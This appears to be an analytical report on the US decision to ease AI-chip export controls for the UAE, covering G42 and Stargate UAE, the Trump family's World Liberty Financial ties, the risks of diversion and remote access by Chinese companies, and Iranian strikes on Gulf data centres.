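BIS gave mainly military reasons for upgrading the UAE. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status only India also held at the time. BIS also credited the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began, according to TNW. BIS also said that the UAE had become a regional leader in export controls and that an American export control officer was stationed there.

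These reasons apply more directly to the military goods in the rule than to AI chips. For the chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the May 2025 framework in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) and says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS did not say how much of that money had arrived. In the rule, it also puts the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, far above the White House's figure.

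### Chip deliveries and the first 200 megawatts

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first chip deliveries would bring the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. Just Security estimated that 200 megawatts would require about twice as many chips as G42's November authorisation covered. The July rule let G42 buy the rest without another licence. Published reports do not give the number of chips delivered.

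The first 200 megawatts were still due to open in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September. The war had changed the larger plan, and four sources said the 5-gigawatt campus would now probably become a network of data centres around the country. Work on the first gigawatt, which would cost $30 billion, was expected to continue with added protection against air attack. G42 said the campus was progressing as planned.

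The opening had still not happened by mid-November. A press release carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) described the 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year".

### The World Liberty Financial stake

While G42 was seeking chips from the US government, Tahnoon had a financial connection to President Trump's family. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that Aryam Investment 1, an investment vehicle he backed, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. The two sides signed the contract four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. World Liberty is a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons founded in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons.

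The company has confirmed the sale, according to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*. The details of the payments come from the Journal's reporting. Aryam paid $250 million up front, including $187 million to Trump family entities, according to EnterpriseAM. The Witkoff family reportedly received at least $31 million, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board, according to the same report. The buyer's representatives at World Liberty were therefore senior executives of G42, which was asking Washington for chips.

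A second deal involved World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to keep its value at one US dollar. The issuer backs the coins with cash or similar assets and can earn interest on those assets. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The deal raised the total value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion.

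MGX spent the $2 billion on a stake in Binance, so the Trumps did not receive a payment of that size. World Liberty benefited from the interest it could earn for as long as Binance held the coins. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return would produce $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to the Democrats' report. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025.

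The business relationship has since grown. In August 2026 the Journal reported that Tahnoon and his co-investors owned 49% of the holding company for a bank that World Liberty plans to open, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). An entity affiliated with the Trump family owns another 38%, according to Cointelegraph's *Abu Dhabi royal backs 49% stake in Trump-linked crypto bank venture* (2026). A federal banking regulator had preliminarily approved the bank a few weeks earlier.

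### Did the money influence chip policy?

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the stake and the chip approvals "corruption, plain and simple" in February 2026. When BIS published the July rule, she called it a "corrupt deal" and demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testify about it. She also cited Trump's financial disclosure in saying that he had made $263 million from the World Liberty sale, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

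The published case for a connection is based largely on timing. Her Democratic colleagues' staff report lists ten decisions after the sale that benefited the UAE and says they raise the "possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The decisions include the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, the May 2025 chip agreement, G42's November authorisation, an arms sale and a pardon for Binance's founder.

Some of these decisions are weak evidence of a quid pro quo. Nvidia and Microsoft had lobbied against the AI Diffusion Rule, and its withdrawal helped dozens of countries. The administration also kept G42 waiting for months after the May agreement. It then authorised the same quantity of chips for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain on the same day, and the Democrats' report does not link Humain to World Liberty.

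The July rule, which came after the staff report, is harder to explain as general policy. It gave special treatment to two companies that Tahnoon chairs, G42 and MGX, and nothing comparable to Saudi companies. The UAE's help in the war could explain why BIS favoured the country, but not why it promised favourable treatment to MGX by name. BIS gave no reason for doing so. CNBC correctly noted that the rule contained no evidence that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty had influenced it, though an official text would be unlikely to include such evidence.

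World Liberty and the White House deny any connection between the deal and chip policy. The company's spokesman, David Wachsman, called the claim that the deal affected policy "100% false" and said that Trump and Witkoff had no role in the sale, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). A person close to Witkoff told the newspaper that Witkoff was briefed on the G42 negotiations as Middle East envoy but did not take part. The White House said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were "no conflicts of interest". Trump can still profit from the company under this arrangement, though the trust may keep him out of its daily business.

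At the February hearing, Helberg instead rejected the idea that the UAE got American chips only because of the investment, according to TNW. He said Washington wants to sell them abroad. That is a reasonable account of the administration's general policy, but it does not settle whether G42 would have received as many chips, or the same freedom from licensing, without the investment.

No public evidence shows that anyone promised chips in return for the money, or that the investment changed an official's decision. A lawsuit and a Senate inquiry could produce more evidence. In October 2026 a shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty. The suit accuses them of "corruptly profiting" from more than $2 billion in UAE-linked deals and alleges that Trump's share violated the Constitution (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*).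 World Liberty replied that it follows all US laws.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, has been investigating World Liberty since May 2025. His investigation covers whether the company took investments from foreign governments, among other questions. On 5 November 2026, as the incoming chair of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he wrote to World Liberty, Binance and others. He gave them until 4 January 2027 to hand over records voluntarily, according to his office's *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption* (2026). If they refuse, he says the subcommittee will consider "alternative measures", which could include subpoenas.

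## Arguments over diversion to China and computing power in autocracies

Critics of the chip sales mainly argue that the chips could end up serving China, and that an autocracy should not hold so much computing power even if no Chinese company ever uses it. Checks on customers can help with the first concern but do very little about the second.

China could benefit from the UAE's chips if a dealer resold them to a Chinese buyer, a Chinese company rented them over the internet, or spies stole the AI models and technical knowledge kept in the same data centres. Much of the evidence that these things happen comes from outside the UAE.

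### Physical resale

In the most prominent current case, Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. The case is evidence about chip smuggling in general and does not involve the UAE or G42.

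The evidence on the UAE mostly concerns its wider record as a trading hub. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns of "significant risks" of export-control and sanctions evasion there. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) pointed to illicit Iranian banking in the country. In November 2026, BIS named five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of chip diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The UAE's absence is only weak reassurance, since BIS had promoted the country to its most favoured group four months earlier and was unlikely to reverse itself so soon.

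David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued in 2025 that advanced chips come in very large server racks, which inspectors can easily count. The argument is a good one where American inspectors can visit a large campus, because missing racks would be obvious, but counting racks would not reveal who was using them. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, a claim that the Megaspeed affair has since made harder to accept.

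### G42's dealings with Chinese companies

Concerns about G42 itself start with its past suppliers and partners. Huawei had sold it servers and other data-centre equipment, and in December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Huawei hardware purchases, according to Fortune (2023). The Democratic staff report for the Senate Banking Committee also lists the genomics company BGI among G42's close partners, and describes both Chinese firms as associated with China's military.

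In July 2024, three months after Microsoft announced its investment in G42, Republican lawmakers warned that large chip shipments to the UAE could give China indirect access to American AI technology, according to an article in Lawfare. G42 was by then cutting its Chinese ties. As well as removing Huawei equipment and selling shares in Chinese companies, it promised to check its business partners against the US government's list of restricted parties, according to Chavez. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that a senior CIA officer had helped persuade G42 to give up Chinese equipment, according to *CIA特工讓阿聯酋G42棄用中設備* (李, 2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. If so, American officials were involved in G42's break with Chinese suppliers and did not have to rely only on the company's assurances.

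The Senate staff report cites reporting that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm, which would make the divestment partly nominal. It also says that US intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing American technology that helped China improve its missiles. This is the most serious public allegation against the company, but the intelligence behind it is not public, and the allegation is not about reselling Nvidia chips. Its relevance to G42 today also depends on whether the transfer came before or after the company cut its Chinese ties.

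Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that "to the best of his knowledge" G42 had severed those ties, and that officials had done "a very thorough due diligence", according to a news report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. His statement is meaningful support for G42, though he did not guarantee that the ties had ended.

### Remote access by Chinese companies

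A Chinese company that can rent chips in Abu Dhabi does not need to smuggle them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led White House policy on chip exports under Biden, said the UAE would become "a back door for China", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

Chinese companies already rent chips this way in other countries. Tang reports that Megaspeed supplies them with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Quartz (2026), but that guidance concerned sales rather than rentals. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that physical export controls did not cover remote access, and the House passed his bill to extend them. McGuire's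 warning about the UAE is a prediction based on the size of the campus and the gap in the rules, and he does not report that Chinese companies are using G42's chips.

Until July 2026 BIS could close this gap for G42 by attaching conditions to its licences. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in Just Security that the July rule, by ending the licence requirement, also ended the limits on Chinese remote access, which BIS had imposed through licences. Their argument holds for G42's new purchases, which no longer need a licence that could carry conditions. Chavez wrote in 2025 that the licences were expected to ban Chinese technology and personnel from the sites, and to require activity logs and American inspection rights. BIS has not published the actual conditions, so outsiders can't tell exactly what G42 was released from.

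The claim is too broad for the UAE as a whole. Under the July rule, buyers not on the approved-entity list still needed licences, and Microsoft's contract with G42 reportedly excludes Chinese customers from the systems it covers. Approved buyers also remained subject to the end-use rules in Part 744. Another rule bars anyone from dealing in controlled goods while knowing of a violation, and Morgan Lewis explains that "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. But renting chips to an ordinary Chinese company was not clearly a violation, so under the July rule alone, G42 could largely decide for itself whether to accept such customers.

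G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, say their controls are strong. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 cited "gold-standard" measures against diversion in October 2025. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has stressed the need for a "verified" system combining export compliance, cybersecurity and physical security, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. Combs reported that he also defended the July rule. Outsiders cannot easily check a company's assurances, so independent verification would answer the critics better, but in March G42 and its American partners were still only exploring the monitoring system for US officials.

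### The November 2026 remote-access rule

BIS closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", if the exporter knows it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. (Under an executive order, the administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

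The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is about 760 H100s, or roughly 150 to 230 of the GB300s that G42 is buying. Operators must add up the computing power they supply at one data centre or across several run as a single system. They also need a licence if they import chips for other customers and later rent more than this amount to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

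The rule very probably applies to G42. BIS put the new requirement in Part 744, and in July it had stated in the Federal Register that being on the approved-entity list "does not overcome" the licence requirements in that part. Its summary of the November rule includes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, but none for approved buyers in the UAE. Becoming an American company would not obviously exempt G42 either, because the requirement depends on whom a data centre serves.

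The central claim in the Just Security article was therefore right about licence conditions when it appeared but outdated by late November. G42 now needs permission before it rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It can still rent them smaller amounts, and BIS will consider applications for larger ones case by case instead of presuming refusal.

Enforcement is the harder problem. BIS requires data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership, but a customer could hide its owners behind a chain of companies. BIS could make logs and inspections a condition of a licensed sale, but under the new rule it relies more on what operators find out and report. It can threaten governments as well as companies. BIS says it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, and the UAE would lose a lot from a downgrade.

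### Stolen models and know-how

Counting racks and limiting rentals would not prevent the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them without moving any chips. The Cipher Brief's *Security will be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center* warned that the Abu Dhabi campus would give adversaries opportunities to reach both the chips and the algorithms running on them. Just Security argues that protecting weights there may become harder now that the US government has less visibility and legal authority. Neither article describes an actual theft from a UAE data centre.

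Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export-control category for model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, but American companies that take weights to the UAE are now mainly responsible for protecting them. Chavez found in October 2025 that Stargate UAE had no formal security agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42.

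### The argument about autocracy

Critics also worry about what a government that its citizens cannot vote out could do with some of the world's largest data centres. This concern would apply even if G42 had never bought anything from Huawei. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon, chairs the company building the campus, and in 2023 he was also its controlling shareholder, according to Fortune (2023).

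Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that the July rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy, and that control over computing power was one of the most valuable geopolitical assets the United States had. If OpenAI or Microsoft came to depend on Abu Dhabi for a large share of its computing capacity, the company would have a strong reason to oppose any American policy that put that capacity at risk, even if the UAE never threatened to cut it off. They also say that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in exchange for the July rule, which suggests it already bargains well.

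Another worry is surveillance. Lawfare describes the UAE as an authoritarian country that has used technology to spy on its citizens and has done little to address concerns about it. The Senate Banking Committee staff report discusses an app that the Emirati government used to track users' movements and conversations. More computing power would let the government analyse far more of what it collects, although refusing it chips would not end surveillance, since it did not need a giant data centre to track people through the app. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now import AI chips without a licence.

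The UAE could also try to build its own frontier models. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, the 35,000 GB300s that BIS authorised for G42 in November 2025 could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for the most advanced models, in about 17 to 25 days. But G42 might not succeed, because frontier developers have moved well past that threshold. Just Security also says G42 has less talent than the big American cloud companies, and cites an estimate that only about 15% of AI workers in the UAE were educated there, compared with nearly 70% of those in the United States. Most new Gulf deals also involve applying existing AI, not training frontier models.

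Analysts have made the autocracy argument more prominently than politicians. The Republican lawmakers warned about China in 2024, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has mainly alleged corruption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that undemocratic governments could in principle seize large data centres on their territory and use the AI running in them. He considered this a smaller danger than China's own AI development. OpenAI, by contrast, is a partner in Stargate UAE.

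### How much computing power, and who would control it

McGuire called the UAE "the first real competitor to the United States and its hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud companies, according to Il Foglio. Electricity use gives a rough sense of the scale. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, 45% of it in the United States. A 5-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or 11% of the world total and just under a quarter of the American one. Its share will be smaller by the time it is finished, because other countries are building quickly too. The UAE would be a major computing hub if it completed the campus, but it is not close to being one yet. The 200 megawatts due to open first would use less than 1% of the 2024 American total.

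American companies would run most of the chips under the May 2025 plan. The last column of the table uses an estimate of power per chip published in Just Security.

| Who would run the chips | Chips a year | Chips over three years | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 400,000 | 1.2 million | 3.4 gigawatts |
| G42 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.9 gigawatts |

The figure for G42 is no longer a ceiling, because the July rule lets it buy as many chips as it can afford until April 2027. In February, Helberg had called the total quota "obviously substantial" and said he knew of no plans to authorise more, according to MEXC. The division is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Chavez expects OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies to operate the AI systems at Stargate UAE while G42 owns the buildings and physical infrastructure. The American operators can refuse a customer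 or shut down a model, but in a serious dispute the Emirati state would control the site and its power supply.

### The case for building in the UAE anyway

Supporters can reply that American operators will keep day-to-day control of most of the computing power. They also argue that refusing to sell would push the UAE towards Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the view that the United States could use its lead in chips to draw the UAE and other "swing states" away from China, by offering them access "with strings attached". G42's break with Huawei is probably the best evidence for this view, but it supports conditional sales, and the July rule removed many of the conditions. The UAE also has options besides American and Chinese suppliers. Its AI fund MGX recently increased its investment in a data centre near Paris anchored by the French company Mistral,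 and Just Security interprets this as interest in alternatives to both countries' technology.

The economic case is that American companies need electricity and money, and the UAE has plenty of both. McGuire objects that sending chips there "exacerbates the already severe chip shortage" and slows AI development in the United States. BIS says the July rule will not compromise the American build-out. Sending chips to Abu Dhabi reduces computing capacity in the United States if American companies have data centres but too few chips to fill them, whereas building in the UAE gives those companies extra capacity if they have chips but too little electricity to run them. The UAE's promise to finance matching data centres in the United States would help more if electricity is the constraint, provided it pays for new power as well as buildings.

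### Iranian strikes on data centres

The war with Iran has weakened the economic case. Data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles in 2026, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, according to an article in Just Security. When the article appeared, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. After a ceasefire collapsed in the summer, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

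Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. One analysis modelled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the capital invested. On those fairly conservative assumptions, it found that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

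*UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a June forum were more optimistic, saying that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. The reported plan to spread the 5-gigawatt campus across the country would limit the damage from any one attack. But it would also give American inspectors more sites to visit and make Sacks's rack count more work.
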